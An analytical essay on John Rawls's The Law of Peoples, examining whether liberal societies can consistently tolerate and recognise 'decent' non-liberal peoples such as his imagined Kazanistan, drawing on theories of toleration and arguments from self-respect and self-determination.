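# Rawls on tolerating decent peoples, and whether liberals can do so consistently

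## Rawls's Law of Peoples and the idea of a decent people

John Rawls (1921–2002) was an American political philosopher who spent much of his career asking which principles of justice suit a democratic society whose citizens regard themselves as free and equal. He answered in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and revised his answer in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Both books mostly treat that society as if it were alone in the world. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) turned to its relations with other societies and argued that liberal societies should accept some non-liberal ones, which he called decent peoples, as equals. The governments of decent peoples keep the peace, respect a short list of human rights and consult their members, but do not give those members equal rights. Many philosophers who admired the earlier books thought liberals could not consistently accept this.

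Rawls calls a conception of justice liberal if it lists certain basic rights and liberties, ranks them above the general good and ideals of human excellence, and assures every citizen the means to use them. Many conceptions fit this description, and his own, justice as fairness, is the most egalitarian of them.

### A question about foreign policy

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls asks what ideals and principles should guide the foreign policy of a reasonably just liberal people. He does not try to design a just world order or tell non-liberal societies how to govern themselves. An essential part of his question, he says, is how far a liberal people should tolerate non-liberal peoples, which means both leaving them free of sanctions and recognising them as equals. He examines the outlook of decent peoples because liberals need assurance that the principles they follow abroad are also reasonable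 from a decent non-liberal point of view.

In 1971 Rawls gave only a few pages to the law of nations, mainly to settle when war is just. On 12 February 1993 he delivered an Oxford Amnesty Lecture, published that year as *The Law of Peoples* (1993). He was never satisfied with it. He reworked the material for three seminars at Princeton in April 1995 and finished the book version during 1997 and 1998.

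Rawls kept the lecture's main structure and added a principle requiring peoples to assist societies in difficulty. His change of vocabulary matters more here. In the lecture he wrote of "well-ordered hierarchical societies", described them as just, and called their religious and philosophical doctrines "not unreasonable". By 1999 he called the societies decent, denied that they were as just or as reasonable as liberal ones, and described their doctrines as only "not fully unreasonable". After this substantial concession, he no longer had to defend the claim that a society without equal liberty is just, but he had to explain why a society that falls short of justice should count as an equal.

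### Pluralism at home and among peoples

Rawls's explanation draws on three ideas from *Political Liberalism*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, he adjusted his theory in that book to an "effectively permanent" diversity of worldviews in modern societies. He called this diversity reasonable pluralism. People who think carefully and in good faith still end up with different religions and philosophies. Rawls regarded this as the normal outcome of human reason under free institutions, and he thought only the oppressive use of state power could undo it.

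A comprehensive doctrine is a religious, philosophical or moral view that covers much of life and not only politics. Catholicism is one, and so are the liberal philosophies of Immanuel Kant and John Stuart Mill. A political conception of justice covers only a society's basic institutions and draws its principles from ideas already present in the public culture of a democracy, so people with different comprehensive doctrines can each accept it. For example, a Catholic may support freedom of worship because of the dignity of the human person, as the Second Vatican Council did in 1965, while a follower of Mill may support it because people flourish when they choose their own way of living.

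Rawls extends this reasoning to relations between peoples. A liberal society respects its citizens' comprehensive doctrines so long as they pursue them in ways compatible with a reasonable political conception of justice. Similarly, he argues, a liberal people should accept a society organised differently so long as its institutions meet certain conditions. The parallel is imperfect, as his own account shows. A liberal people as such has no comprehensive doctrine, though its citizens and their associations do. A decent people may well have one, often a religion, and its idea of justice is part of that doctrine, so Rawls says that this idea is not a political conception in his sense.

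### Peoples and states

Rawls deliberately chose the word "peoples" over "states". A liberal people, as Rawls describes it, has a reasonably just constitutional government under its members' control, members united by what Mill called "common sympathies", and a moral character, meaning a firm attachment to some conception of right and justice. States in the traditional theory of international relations lack this moral character. They pursue power and advantage, and for some three centuries international law gave them two powers of sovereignty that Rawls rejects: the right to go to war for reasons of policy and the right to do as they will with persons inside their borders. Peoples also want to protect their territory, security and institutions, and to be respected as equals by other peoples, but they pursue these aims within fair terms that they are prepared to grant to others. Rawls calls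 the peoples that follow shared principles in this way the Society of Peoples, and the principles themselves the Law of Peoples.

An early essay on the 1993 lecture in The New York Review of Books argued that Rawls's peoples are simply states, since he had defined them as corporate bodies organised by their governments. It also objected that many such bodies, including Yugoslavia, the Soviet Union, Sudan and Rwanda, were then breaking down because their inhabitants disagreed about who belonged to the people. In the 1999 book, Rawls responds to the first objection by explaining how a people's motives differ from a state's. He says little about the second. He grants that conquest and immigration have mixed populations nearly everywhere, and hopes that principles worked out for the simple case will later help with the difficult ones. Anyone who applies his theory to a country divided over its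 own membership therefore has to work out how to settle who belongs.

Rawls sorts domestic societies into five types. Liberal peoples and decent peoples are both well-ordered, and together they make up the Society of Peoples. Outlaw states refuse to comply with the Law of Peoples. Burdened societies face historical, social and economic circumstances that make a well-ordered regime, whether liberal or decent, very hard to achieve. In benevolent absolutisms, the rulers honour human rights, or most of them (Rawls words it both ways), but allow their subjects no meaningful part in political decisions. Rawls therefore does not count these societies as well-ordered, so honouring human rights is not enough to make a society decent.

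### How the principles are chosen

To find the principles for this society, Rawls returns to the original position, the thought experiment about a fair agreement that made *A Theory of Justice* famous. In it, representatives of a society's citizens choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides from them the wealth, class and religion of the people they represent, so they cannot tilt the principles towards a particular group. Rawls takes the principles they would choose to be the ones that people here and now would accept as fair.

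In the second use of the device, the representatives speak for whole liberal peoples. Rawls hides from them the size of their people's territory and population, its relative strength, its natural resources and its level of economic development. They do know that they represent liberal societies. What they want, according to a chapter of commentary on Rawls that is also titled *The Law of Peoples*, is above all to keep their own people's institutions just, and not to gain wealth or power. They settle on eight principles, most of them familiar from international law:

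1. Peoples are free and independent, and other peoples must respect this.
2. They keep their treaties.
3. They are equal parties to the agreements that bind them.
4. They do not intervene in one another's affairs.
5. They may fight in self-defence but may not start wars for other reasons.
6. They honour human rights.
7. They observe limits on how they fight.
8. They assist peoples whose circumstances prevent a just or decent regime.

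Some of these need qualification. The fourth, for instance, does not shield a government that commits grave violations of human rights.

The third use of the original position is for decent peoples, whose representatives meet separately. Rawls reasons that they would adopt the same eight principles. Decent peoples do not wage aggressive war, so their representatives respect the independence of others and regard an equal footing among peoples as fair. Decent peoples also hold an idea of the common good, so their representatives want to protect the human rights, welfare and security of those they speak for. They value trade and assistance between peoples in times of need. Rawls does not use an original position for a decent people's internal constitution. He says that an original position for domestic justice is a liberal idea, and that only equals can take part in one. The agreement therefore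 covers how peoples treat each other and does not change a decent people's domestic inequalities.

### What makes a people decent

Rawls describes in detail only one kind of decent people, the decent hierarchical people, and allows that there may be others. A decent hierarchical people must meet two criteria. The first is that the society has no aggressive aims, pursues its ends through diplomacy and trade, and respects other societies' political order, including the religious and civil liberties people enjoy there. The second concerns its system of law and has three parts. The law must secure human rights for all members. It must also place genuine moral duties on everyone in the territory, duties that people can recognise as fitting their shared idea of justice, unlike orders backed only by force. Judges and officials must sincerely and not unreasonably believe that an idea of the common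 good guides the law, and be willing to defend the law publicly on that basis.

Rawls lists only a few human rights. The right to life includes the means of subsistence and security. The right to liberty rules out slavery, serfdom and forced occupation, and gives people enough liberty of conscience to be free in their religion and their thinking. People also have a right to own personal property and a right to formal equality, which requires the law to treat similar cases alike. He accepts Articles 3 to 18 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights as human rights proper, subject to questions of interpretation. He reads Article 1, which declares all human beings free and equal in dignity and rights, as stating a liberal aspiration. Article 21, on elections by universal and equal suffrage, is not among the articles he accepts as human rights proper. He limits the list to rights without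 which there is no social cooperation of any kind, only command by force, as in a slave society. He hopes that this basis will let peoples accept the list without first accepting a Western or religious theory of human nature.

Rawls sets out and explains the criteria for decency rather than deriving them from a definition, and he leaves readers to judge whether a society that meets them deserves acceptance. He conjectures that most, though not all, reasonable citizens of a liberal society would accept it. This is modest support for criteria with such important consequences, since other peoples must treat a people that meets them as an equal and may not sanction it.

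The members of a decent people are not equal citizens. The law regards them first as members of groups, such as associations, corporations and estates. A body representing each group takes part in what Rawls calls a decent consultation hierarchy, in which the rulers must hear every group before they decide. The principle of one person, one vote does not apply. Rawls reports, without adopting, Hegel's defence of this arrangement, which is that voting by separate individuals dissolves a people into isolated atoms. Members also lack equal liberty of conscience. One religion may dominate the state and enjoy privileges, provided the authorities persecute no other religion and let people emigrate, with help if they need it. Members can object to policy through their groups, and officials owe them a serious reply. The commentary chapter *The Law of Peoples* says that a decent society may give its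 members no political rights at all, which is hard to reconcile with Rawls's insistence on a substantial political role for them. Rawls says plainly that, judged by liberal principles, a decent society does not treat its own members justly.

### Kazanistan

To show how these features might fit together, Rawls imagines a Muslim country called Kazanistan. Its law does not separate religion from the state. Only Muslims may hold the high political and judicial offices and influence the government's main decisions, including decisions on foreign affairs. Members of other religions may worship without fear and keep most other civic rights. The government encourages them to maintain their own cultural life and to take part in that of the wider society. Non-Muslims may serve in the armed forces and rise to the higher ranks of command. The country's theologians interpret jihad as a spiritual and moral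 duty, and its rulers, unlike most in history, have not sought an empire.

A Christian lawyer in Kazanistan can attend church openly, own a house, publish on contract law, change careers and become a general, and sit on the body that speaks for Christians when the government consults them. If that body objects to a policy, officials must answer the objection on its merits. But religion alone bars the lawyer, however able, from ever becoming a high judge or government minister. In a liberal democracy all offices are, in principle, open to every citizen, and Rawls calls excluding people from office by religion a fundamental difference between the two kinds of regime. The restriction is a good test of his position because nobody in the example suffers violence or persecution, so an objection to Kazanistan has to rest on the inequality itself.

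Rawls claims only that a society like his imagined Kazanistan is possible. He says it is decent, though not perfectly just, and it has some precedent in the Ottoman Empire, which tolerated Jews and Christians and even invited them to settle in its capital. The precedent is partial because the Ottomans were also conquerors. The commentary chapter *The Law of Peoples* observes that no existing society seems to fit the description of a decent hierarchical people, and that none fits Rawls's description of a well-ordered liberal society either. Rawls had made much the same point, that neither exists if the standards are very high.

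The bigger doubt is whether such a government could in practice respect human rights for long without democracy. Some writers argue from historical experience that it could not. In a footnote, Rawls accepts that this may be true. He describes his own remarks as conceptual. He is asking whether we can imagine such a society and whether, if it existed, we would judge that liberals should tolerate it politically.

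## Toleration as restraint and as recognition

When Rawls asks whether liberals should tolerate a society like Kazanistan, he means more by "tolerate" than most philosophers do. In the usual sense, people tolerate something when they think it wrong but refrain from acting against it. Rawls asks liberal peoples to show this restraint and also to treat a decent people as an equal. It is not obvious that liberals who grant this equal standing can go on saying that the decent people's institutions are unjust.

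### Objection, acceptance and a limit

Rainer Forst sets out the common analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Toleration*, drawing on Preston King's 1976 account of the components of toleration. A tolerant person objects to a belief or practice but also has a reason to accept it. Her toleration reaches its limit when her reasons for rejecting the belief or practice become stronger than her reasons for accepting it.

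Suppose a vegetarian believes that killing animals for food is wrong. She eats with friends who order steak, and she would vote against a ban on meat because she thinks people are entitled to decide for themselves whether to eat it. But she would report a neighbour who starved his dog. If she had no objection to eating meat, she would be indifferent to her friends' choices or approve of them, rather than tolerate them. Her reason for opposing the ban outweighs her objection without cancelling it, which is how Forst describes reasons for acceptance in *Between Domination and Justice*.

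The tolerant person's motive matters too. Cohen, in *Defining Toleration*, counts restraint as toleration only if it is intentional and principled. Affolter (2010), in *Tolerance as a Moral and Political Virtue*, imagines Alice, who disapproves of private schools but earns much of her income by catering for their fundraisers. She tolerates the schools in the morally interesting sense if she keeps quiet because she believes parents have a right to choose, but not if she does so to protect her business. David Heyd similarly distinguishes tolerance from restraint based on fear or the need for compromise. On Forst's account, a tolerant person need not have the power to suppress what she dislikes. A weak minority can be tolerant if it would leave others alone once it became strong.

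### What recognition adds

For Rawls, tolerating a people means refraining from using military, economic or diplomatic sanctions to make it change its ways. It also means recognising that people as an equal participating member, in good standing, of the Society of Peoples. Membership brings rights and obligations, including a "duty of civility", which requires decent and liberal peoples alike to explain their actions to one another with reasons suited to a society of many religions and philosophies.

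Peoples can owe a regime restraint without owing it recognition, as the case of benevolent absolutisms shows. The rulers of these regimes honour human rights but deny their subjects a political role. Rawls holds that a regime's respect for human rights is enough to rule out forceful intervention, in which he includes diplomatic and economic sanctions. An absolutism that honours the full list of human rights should therefore be safe from sanctions, just as a decent people is. But because it is not well-ordered, it does not belong to the Society of Peoples as an equal member.

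Forst's distinction between conceptions of toleration also helps to place Rawls's view. Under the permission conception, an authority lets a minority live by its own beliefs as long as the minority accepts a lower position. Forst's example is the Edict of Nantes of 1598, which gave Protestants limited freedom in Catholic France. Goethe had this kind of toleration in mind when he wrote that to tolerate is to insult, and that tolerance should lead to recognition. Under the respect conception, people who disagree deeply about religion and the good life regard each other as moral and political equals and look for common rules that favour neither side. Refraining from sanctions would by itself be compatible with mere permission. Rawls also requires recognition, which is close to the respect conception, applied to peoples instead of citizens.

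The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the Ottoman Empire as a case of permission, since its rulers tolerated Jews and Christians to some extent but did not treat them as equals. Yet Rawls cites the same empire as a precedent for Kazanistan. Awkwardly, he is asking liberal peoples to give Kazanistan's government the equal standing that it denies to its Christian members.

Rawls anticipated the complaint that this is inconsistent. His critic holds that equality matters between individuals, so a society should be treated as an equal only if it treats its members equally. Rawls replies that equality can also hold between collective bodies, when that suits the case. A government may consult the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals on some policy, although the Catholic Church is hierarchical and the Congregational one is not. Two universities may deal with each other as equals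 even if one picks its president by consulting recognised groups and the other by an election in which undergraduates vote.

These examples show that institutions can be equals without being egalitarian inside, but they give less support to equal standing for governments. A liberal state protects the rights of people who belong to the churches and universities within it, whereas Kazanistan's Christians have no authority above their government to turn to. Rawls therefore needs a separate argument for giving governments equal standing. He relies on how decent peoples behave abroad and on features of their domestic institutions that he thinks deserve respect.

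### Whether Rawls keeps the objection

Rawls recognises decent societies as equals but still objects to them. He says that, by liberal principles, neither a decent society nor a world that includes one is fully just, and he accepts that "permitting this injustice" needs strong reasons. He also says he believes liberal constitutional democracy is superior to other forms of society.

His account of those strong reasons fits the common analysis well. He writes that the moral and legal requirements a decent society meets are enough to "override" the political reasons for imposing sanctions on it. An overridden reason still exists, so the objection remains. Rawls had called such societies just in 1993, and when he later stopped doing so, he moved closer to toleration in the ordinary sense.

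It is still odd for a theory of justice to require people to permit injustice. Forst discusses the general form of this puzzle, in which it seems morally right to tolerate what is morally wrong. His solution is to distinguish kinds of moral reasons and rank some above others. In Rawls's case, the reasons for objecting to a decent people concern how it treats its own members. The reasons for accepting it concern how it treats other peoples, the respect its institutions deserve, and the mutual respect among peoples, which Rawls regards as part of the basic structure of their common society. He gives this wider structure priority over the lack of liberal justice inside a decent society. The ranking is consistent, but that does not settle whether a liberal should accept it, which is the point his critics press hardest.

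Also, if toleration includes recognition, liberals' objections to the societies they tolerate cannot be too serious. Pietro Maffettone, who defends Rawls in *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples*, points out that toleration based on respect would make little sense if decent societies were internally oppressive. A government can have good reasons not to attack an oppressive regime, but it can hardly respect how that regime rules. Maffettone answers that decent peoples are not fully just, but that liberals can still respect their institutions and foreign policy. Rawls needs decent peoples to be unjust enough that liberals have something to tolerate, but not so unjust that liberals cannot respect them. His argument therefore depends heavily on his claim that the people of Kazanistan have real human rights and a real say.

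Rawls holds that liberal and decent peoples do not tolerate outlaw states, which raises the question of who has the authority to set this limit. In *International Toleration*, the philosopher Kok-Chor Tan (2005) reports the international lawyer Martti Koskenniemi's worry that Rawls turns those who think differently into enemies of humanity. Tan rejects much of Rawls's theory from a cosmopolitan standpoint, which takes individuals rather than peoples as the basic unit of concern. But he defends Rawls here, arguing that liberals condemn outlaw states for refusing principles that all reasonable peoples accept, including non-liberal peoples, and not for rejecting a liberal outlook. This is a partial answer, since it shows that the limit does not exclude all non-liberal peoples. But Rawls made respect for these principles a condition of counting as decent, so the agreement of decent peoples is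 not independent evidence that the limit is in the right place.

### Judging and enforcing

Tan is more critical of what Rawls says about decent peoples. He starts from a distinction, borrowed from the political philosopher Will Kymlicka, between judging a practice wrong and enforcing that judgement. Liberals may judge an outlaw regime illegitimate and still be wrong to invade it, because a justified war must meet further conditions, such as being a last resort and having a reasonable chance of success.

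Tan then argues that Rawls's principle of toleration is mainly about judgement. If it were only about intervention, outlaw states that nobody may invade would be in the same position as decent peoples. They are not, because outlaw states reject the shared principles that decent peoples accept. Tan concludes that, for Rawls, there is "no principled reason to condemn or criticize decent peoples". Tan considers this a serious fault because it leaves liberal peoples unable to side with the members of decent societies who want equal freedom.

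As an account of Rawls's text, Tan's conclusion is too strong. Rawls says that critical objections to decent societies will continue, and that raising them is "the right of liberal peoples". These objections may rest on a religious or philosophical doctrine, or on political liberalism. An objection that rests on political liberalism is surely a principled one. Rawls adds that making such an objection is fully consistent with the liberties and integrity of the decent society.

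Tan cites the passage and takes it to mean that private citizens may speak out against decent peoples and organise peacefully for their reform. He says that a theory which forbade this would be a perversion of liberalism. But he is already conceding a lot, because if citizens may criticise Kazanistan on liberal grounds, then liberal grounds for criticism exist. And in the passage Rawls gives the right to liberal peoples, and does not suggest that only private individuals may use it.

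I think the disagreement becomes clearer once two judgements are separated.

 

A liberal might judge that Kazanistan wrongs its Christian members by keeping them out of the high courts. She might then conclude that Kazanistan is not entitled to be an equal member of the Society of Peoples. Rawls allows the first judgement but denies that the second follows from it. A liberal critic may tell Kazanistan's rulers that they treat Christians unjustly by liberal principles, but not that they have broken the rules all peoples share, because the Law of Peoples has no rule against religious tests for office.

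Tan mainly objects to the judgement about standing. He says that the concession to private critics misses the point, because a principle of toleration regulates institutions, and the issue is which international institutions should exist. Even if citizens protest, the rules of the Society of Peoples will still treat the decent government as a full member. Tan is right about this, and Rawls intends it. They disagree about whether a government that denies its members equal freedom should lose its equal standing, and Rawls's permission to criticise does not settle that.

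Rawls also leaves unclear how far a government may take its critical objections. Scanlon observes in *The Difficulty of Tolerance* that respect for other people does not require us to give up our disagreements with them, but does limit how we pursue them. A foreign minister who calls Kazanistan's rule about judges unjust in an interview seems to be using the right that Rawls describes. If her government sponsors a resolution every year to shame Kazanistan into dropping the rule, this starts to look like a diplomatic measure meant to make a people change its ways, which Rawls's definition of toleration excludes. The duty of civility helps a little. Officials must justify their policies towards other peoples by the principles of the Law of Peoples, so the minister could not give the rule about judges as her reason for refusing a treaty. The duty is less help with the many diplomatic acts that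 fall between giving an interview and refusing a treaty.

### Approval, recognition, forbearance and weakness

A government that leaves another society alone may simply approve of it, in which case it has nothing to tolerate. For example, Denmark's government is not tolerating Norway's elections if it thinks they are fair.

A liberal society may recognise another society as an equal while objecting to something about it. A familiar example is a Catholic and an atheist in the same democracy. Each thinks the other is badly mistaken about God, but each accepts the other as a citizen with an equal vote, and neither thinks the other needs her permission to cast it.

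A liberal society may put up with another from a position of superiority, as the French crown put up with Protestants under the Edict of Nantes. The stronger party may have principled reasons for this, such as a belief that forcing people's consciences is wrong, but it still sets the terms.

A society may also accept another out of weakness. Philosophers call the result a modus vivendi, an arrangement that each side keeps because it cannot do better by fighting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, a compromise between the Catholic and Lutheran powers of the Holy Roman Empire, which were roughly equal in strength. If one side becomes stronger, it may no longer see any reason to tolerate the other.

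One way to tell these attitudes apart is to ask what a government would do if it became much stronger. Affolter quotes Tan as saying that when we find a way of life tolerable, we accept it even if we have the power to change it, but when practical constraints force us to accommodate it, we should be ready to act once they are gone.

Rawls wants his toleration to pass this test. He takes seriously the danger that sanctions against decent societies will involve error, miscalculation and arrogance, but he also opposes them because these societies have institutional features that deserve respect. A liberal people that could impose its own institutions without risk would therefore still have a reason not to. Rawls expects much less from expansionist societies, which could accept the Law of Peoples only as a modus vivendi.

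Rawls also hopes that decent peoples will become more liberal on their own if liberal peoples respect them, but restraint based on this hope is harder to count as toleration. Affolter describes a father who leaves his son's death metal records alone only because he expects the boy to grow out of them, and who would burn them if he thought that would work. Affolter denies that this is toleration. If the hope of reform were Rawls's only reason for restraint, liberal peoples would be in the same position as the father.

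Rawls cannot simply approve of Kazanistan without dropping the judgement that it treats some of its members unjustly. Putting up with it is a more serious alternative, and Tan favours something close to this. He accepts that liberals may have to accommodate decent peoples under present conditions, but he wants liberals to keep aiming for a world of liberal states and to withhold full moral membership from decent peoples in the meantime.

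Rawls's method of argument rules out toleration as restraint alone. He wants decent peoples to adopt the Law of Peoples for their own reasons, as equal parties to an agreement, so that their peace with liberal peoples does not depend on who is stronger. If liberal peoples only refrained from interfering, they would be setting the terms, and decent peoples would have reason to keep those terms only while they were weaker. Rawls therefore needs recognition to secure the kind of peace he wants. A critic can accept this and still deny that decent governments deserve recognition, in which case she will conclude that liberals should settle for a less ambitious peace.

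## The self-respect and self-determination of peoples

Rawls gives two reasons for recognizing decent governments besides the peace this might secure. The first is that liberal pressure would wound the self-respect of peoples and their members. The second is that it is good for a people to decide its own future. He presents these reasons together, but they are different. A foreign newspaper that calls Kazanistan backward insults its people without taking any decision away from them. A foreign bank that politely makes a loan conditional on a new constitution gains some control over the country's politics, though it may insult nobody.

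### The argument from self-respect

The argument about self-respect takes up about a page, and Rawls restates it near the end of the book. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. Peoples take a proper pride in their history and achievements, and they want other peoples to respect them as equals.
2. If liberal peoples required every society to be liberal, and imposed sanctions on those that were not, they would deny decent peoples this respect.
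3. The denial may wound the self-respect of a decent people and of its individual members, and may lead to great bitterness and resentment.
4. Liberal peoples need strong reasons to deny respect to another people.
5. Decent peoples give them no such reasons, because they protect human rights, give their members a substantial political role, and allow dissent and answer it.
6. Liberal peoples should therefore accept decent peoples as members in good standing and not require them to become liberal.

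A people's pride has to be "proper". Rawls connects it with what Rousseau called *amour-propre*, a concern for one's standing in the eyes of others, which can turn into arrogance. Pride is proper if the respect a people asks for is consistent with the equality of all peoples, and just peoples are ready to give the same respect in return. A king who wants his neighbours to fear him does not meet this condition. A people's interest in self-respect is separate from its interest in safety. Rawls thinks, for example, that Germany's demand of France before the First World War was so unreasonable that no self-respecting liberal people could be expected to accept it.

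It is less obvious that pressing others to be liberal denies them respect. Suppose Canada asks every government, including its own, to open all public offices to people of every religion. Canada claims no privilege for itself. But Rawls says that the Law of Peoples may ask of other societies only what they can reasonably grant without accepting a position of inferiority or domination. If Canada enforced its rule with trade sanctions, Kazanistan would have to change the place of Islam in its constitution because of a foreign threat, while Canada would not have to change anything. So sanctions would plausibly deny Kazanistan respect, even if the rule behind them applied to everybody.

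Liberal pressure would probably cause resentment in many cases, but resentment does not always count. Rawls himself says that if citizens of a poorer country feel inferior to citizens of a richer one, this is a problem only if their feelings are justified. By the same standard, a decent people's resentment of liberal pressure matters only if the pressure is wrong, which is what the argument is meant to show. The American Civil War is a harder example. Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, reportedly told a peace mission in 1864 that the South was fighting for independence and not for slavery. Many white Southerners surely resented the North's contempt for their institutions. Rawls gives this no weight, because he holds that the South had no right to secede in order to preserve slavery, which violated the human rights of nearly half its population. Resentment therefore supports a people's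 claim to toleration only if that people qualifies for respect on other grounds.

Rawls's argument depends mostly on the claim that decent peoples give liberals no strong reason to deny them respect. He supports it by listing complaints that liberals cannot make, but he omits the complaint that decent peoples deny some of their members equal freedom, which liberals can make. His most important reason for permitting this injustice is mutual respect among peoples.

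Rawls holds that liberals need strong reasons both to deny respect to a decent people and to tolerate the injustice inside it. If that injustice were itself a strong reason to deny respect, Rawls could not defend tolerating it by appealing to the importance of respect. He needs a separate explanation of why decent peoples deserve respect despite how they treat some of their members.

### Whose self-respect counts

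A people has no feelings apart from those of its members, so it is unclear how anyone could wound its self-respect. One answer is that a people is an agent in its own right. Katzer (2022), in *Rawls's List of Human Rights and Self-Determination of Peoples*, reports the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that Rawls's peoples are collective agents, held together partly by shared ideas that could be developed into a theory of justice. Wu's *Rawlsian Toleration among Peoples and Its Critics* takes up a related argument that the philosopher Leif Wenar makes against cosmopolitans. Wenar argues that anyone who thinks nations may defend themselves and must keep their treaties already accepts that nations have some rights and duties.

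But a limited company can own property and break a contract, and nobody thinks it has self-respect. Even if a people had self-respect separate from that of any member, a liberal would ask why it should matter more than the freedom of actual persons.

A more modest answer is that a people's self-respect is an attitude its members share. This fits Rawls's definition of self-respect as resting on a people's "common awareness" of its past trials and cultural accomplishments, since only persons can be aware of such things. An Indian lawyer who read in 1920 that Indians were unfit to govern themselves had reason to feel insulted, even though the author had never heard of her. Her nationality was part of how she thought of herself, and the author had treated it as a mark of inferiority.

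If the self-respect at stake belongs to persons, it matters which persons would lose it. Suppose liberal peoples threaten to stop buying Kazanistan's cotton until it opens its high courts to people of all religions. A Muslim judge may feel that foreigners despise his country's law. A Christian lawyer who can never become a high judge may be just as angry, because she loves the country too and is tired of hearing foreigners call it backward. Or she may be glad that somebody has finally noticed her, and she may well feel both angry and glad.

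Rawls imagines that Kazanistan's minorities are loyal, that they have supported the government in times of danger, and that Muslims do not treat them as inferior in public or social relations. He therefore expects Muslims and Christians to share the anger at foreign pressure. But in a passage about wealth, he also says that liberal and decent societies alike must guard against conventions that create ranks marked by expressions of deference, because these "may unjustly wound the self-respect" of people who lack the rank. By this standard, Rawls should object if Kazanistan's Christians had to step off the pavement whenever a Muslim walked by. A law that keeps them off the high courts seems likely to wound them at least as much, since it publicly bars people of their religion from such power.

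### Self-respect and equal liberty at home

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls explains why a law of this kind is wounding. He calls self-respect perhaps the most important primary good, meaning a good that people need whatever else they want from life. It consists of a person's conviction that her plan of life is worth carrying out and her confidence that she can carry it out. Without self-respect, he says, nothing may seem worth doing. A person's self-respect depends partly on whether others value what she is and does.

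Later in the same book, Rawls uses this idea to defend the priority of equal basic liberties. He argues that people's self-respect in a just society rests on the equal distribution of basic rights and liberties, which everyone knows about, and not on their share of income. He thinks citizens with less political liberty than others would find it humiliating to be confronted with their lower rank whenever they took part in public life. The Christian lawyer is in this position each time she argues a case before a court on which she can never serve as a judge.

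In *Defending Rawls's Law of Peoples against Cosmopolitan Critiques*, Wei (2012) argues that Rawls can nevertheless hold both views. For Wei, the self-respect of individuals is the basic concern of both theories. People get it from being able to form and pursue a plan of life, and from working with others to maintain and develop their society. Citizens of a liberal society need equal liberties for this because liberal ideals are part of a political culture that they and earlier generations built together. Members of a decent society can gain self-respect from different institutions, provided those institutions support their capacity to make and pursue plans, alone or together, and maintaining their society is one of the things they pursue. Outsiders who force such a society to change damage a source of its members' self-respect. Wei concludes that Rawls has not abandoned individuals for the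 sake of communities.

This works well for the Muslim judge, who believes in the institutions he serves. It works less well for the lawyer, who is excluded because her country's constitution favours a religion she does not believe in. Rawls conjectures that non-Muslims in Kazanistan would understand its special priorities and regard them as significant, even if they were less attached to some of them. Perhaps they would, but the lawyer could understand why most of her compatriots want Muslim judges without finding that the rule supports her own sense of worth.

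*A Theory of Justice* also briefly discusses how people in feudal and caste societies can live with a low rank. They compare themselves mainly with others of the same rank and believe that religion or nature has fixed the ranks. Rawls thinks this works only while people hold that belief, which he assumes to be false, and that they will move towards equal liberty once they give it up. Kazanistan's Christians do not accept the majority's religion. They also have a right to emigrate, and they live in a country that trades and negotiates with liberal peoples, so they are likely to know that Christians elsewhere can become judges.

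Rawls could accept that the lawyer loses some self-respect under Kazanistan's constitution and reply that sanctions would make many more people lose theirs. This reply would be uncomfortable for him, because *A Theory of Justice* does not allow a state to deny a minority basic liberties to make the majority feel better. If a religious majority in a liberal country said that it would feel humiliated by an atheist judge, Rawls would not let it bar atheists from becoming judges.

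Rawls has a better reply: the lawyer is excluded by her own government, not by liberal ones. His domestic principles govern how a state treats its own citizens and don't directly settle how it should respond to another state's wrongs. This distinction makes the two books consistent. The appeal to self-respect gives outsiders a good reason to avoid threats and contempt, which may hurt the lawyer as well as the judge. It gives them a weaker reason to treat the government that excludes her as an equal in good standing.

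### Effects and merit

Much of what Rawls says about self-respect concerns the effects of withholding respect. He says that contempt on one side and resentment on the other "can only cause damage", while respect may encourage reform. His claim that decent institutions "deserve respect" gives a different kind of reason, because someone can deserve respect even if she would not notice its absence.

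Two imaginary cases show that Rawls's argument for recognising decent peoples has to rest on the merits of their institutions. In one, a decent people is so self-confident that foreign contempt does not bother it. In the other, the subjects of a benevolent absolutism adore their king and would be furious if foreigners slighted him. Concern about resentment alone would favour recognising the absolutism and would give no reason to recognise the decent people. Rawls does the opposite, admitting the decent people to the Society of Peoples and leaving out the absolutism. The harm that disrespect does gives liberals a further reason to be careful.

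Merit comes in degrees, however, and Rawls wants decent peoples to have the same standing as liberal ones. He faced a similar problem about persons, who differ in their moral and intellectual abilities. In a passage of *Political Liberalism* that Wei quotes, he says that persons are equal because they all have the relevant moral and rational powers to the "requisite minimum degree". Similarly, a driver who barely passed the driving test has the same right to use the road as one who passed easily. If decency is a threshold of this kind, two societies can have equal standing even if one is more just.

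This explains how equal standing is possible, but it does not show that decency is the right threshold. Liberals could set the threshold at equal basic liberties instead. They also have a reason to be stricter with governments than with persons, because a government that keeps a religious test for judges could abolish it, while a person cannot help lacking the ability to reason.

Rawls defends the lower threshold by pointing out that liberal societies differ widely in how egalitarian they are and tolerate these differences among themselves. He asks whether the institutions of some hierarchical societies might be tolerable in a similar way, and says he believes they are. But the comparison is weakest on equal citizenship, where he needs it most. Sweden and the United States differ a great deal over taxes and health care, but neither has a law that keeps Christians or Muslims from becoming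 judges. The argument from self-respect therefore depends on judging that consultation and basic human rights are enough to earn a people equal respect. A people's self-respect will not persuade a liberal who thinks equal citizenship is also necessary.

### The good of deciding one's own future

The argument from self-determination may be stronger, since a people can have a claim to run its own affairs even if outsiders do not admire how it does so. Rawls says that, other things being equal, it is good for individuals and associations to be attached to their own culture and to take part in its common public and civic life. He says "this is no small thing" and treats it as a reason to leave peoples significant room for self-determination. He sets aside whether some cultures and ways of life are good in themselves, though he believes they are, so his argument does not require liberals to think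 highly of Kazanistan's culture.

Rawls explains self-determination mostly through an example about wealth. Two peoples, each liberal or decent, start out with the same wealth and population. One decides to industrialise and save more, while the other prefers a pastoral and leisurely life. Some decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls thinks it would be wrong to tax the first people for the benefit of the second, because both were free to choose and each is responsible for the result. The same idea underlies his claims that decent societies should have the opportunity to decide their future for themselves, and that liberal foreign policy should not even appear coercive.

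Rawls holds that a people may not claim self-determination to subjugate another people or to escape condemnation for violating human rights.

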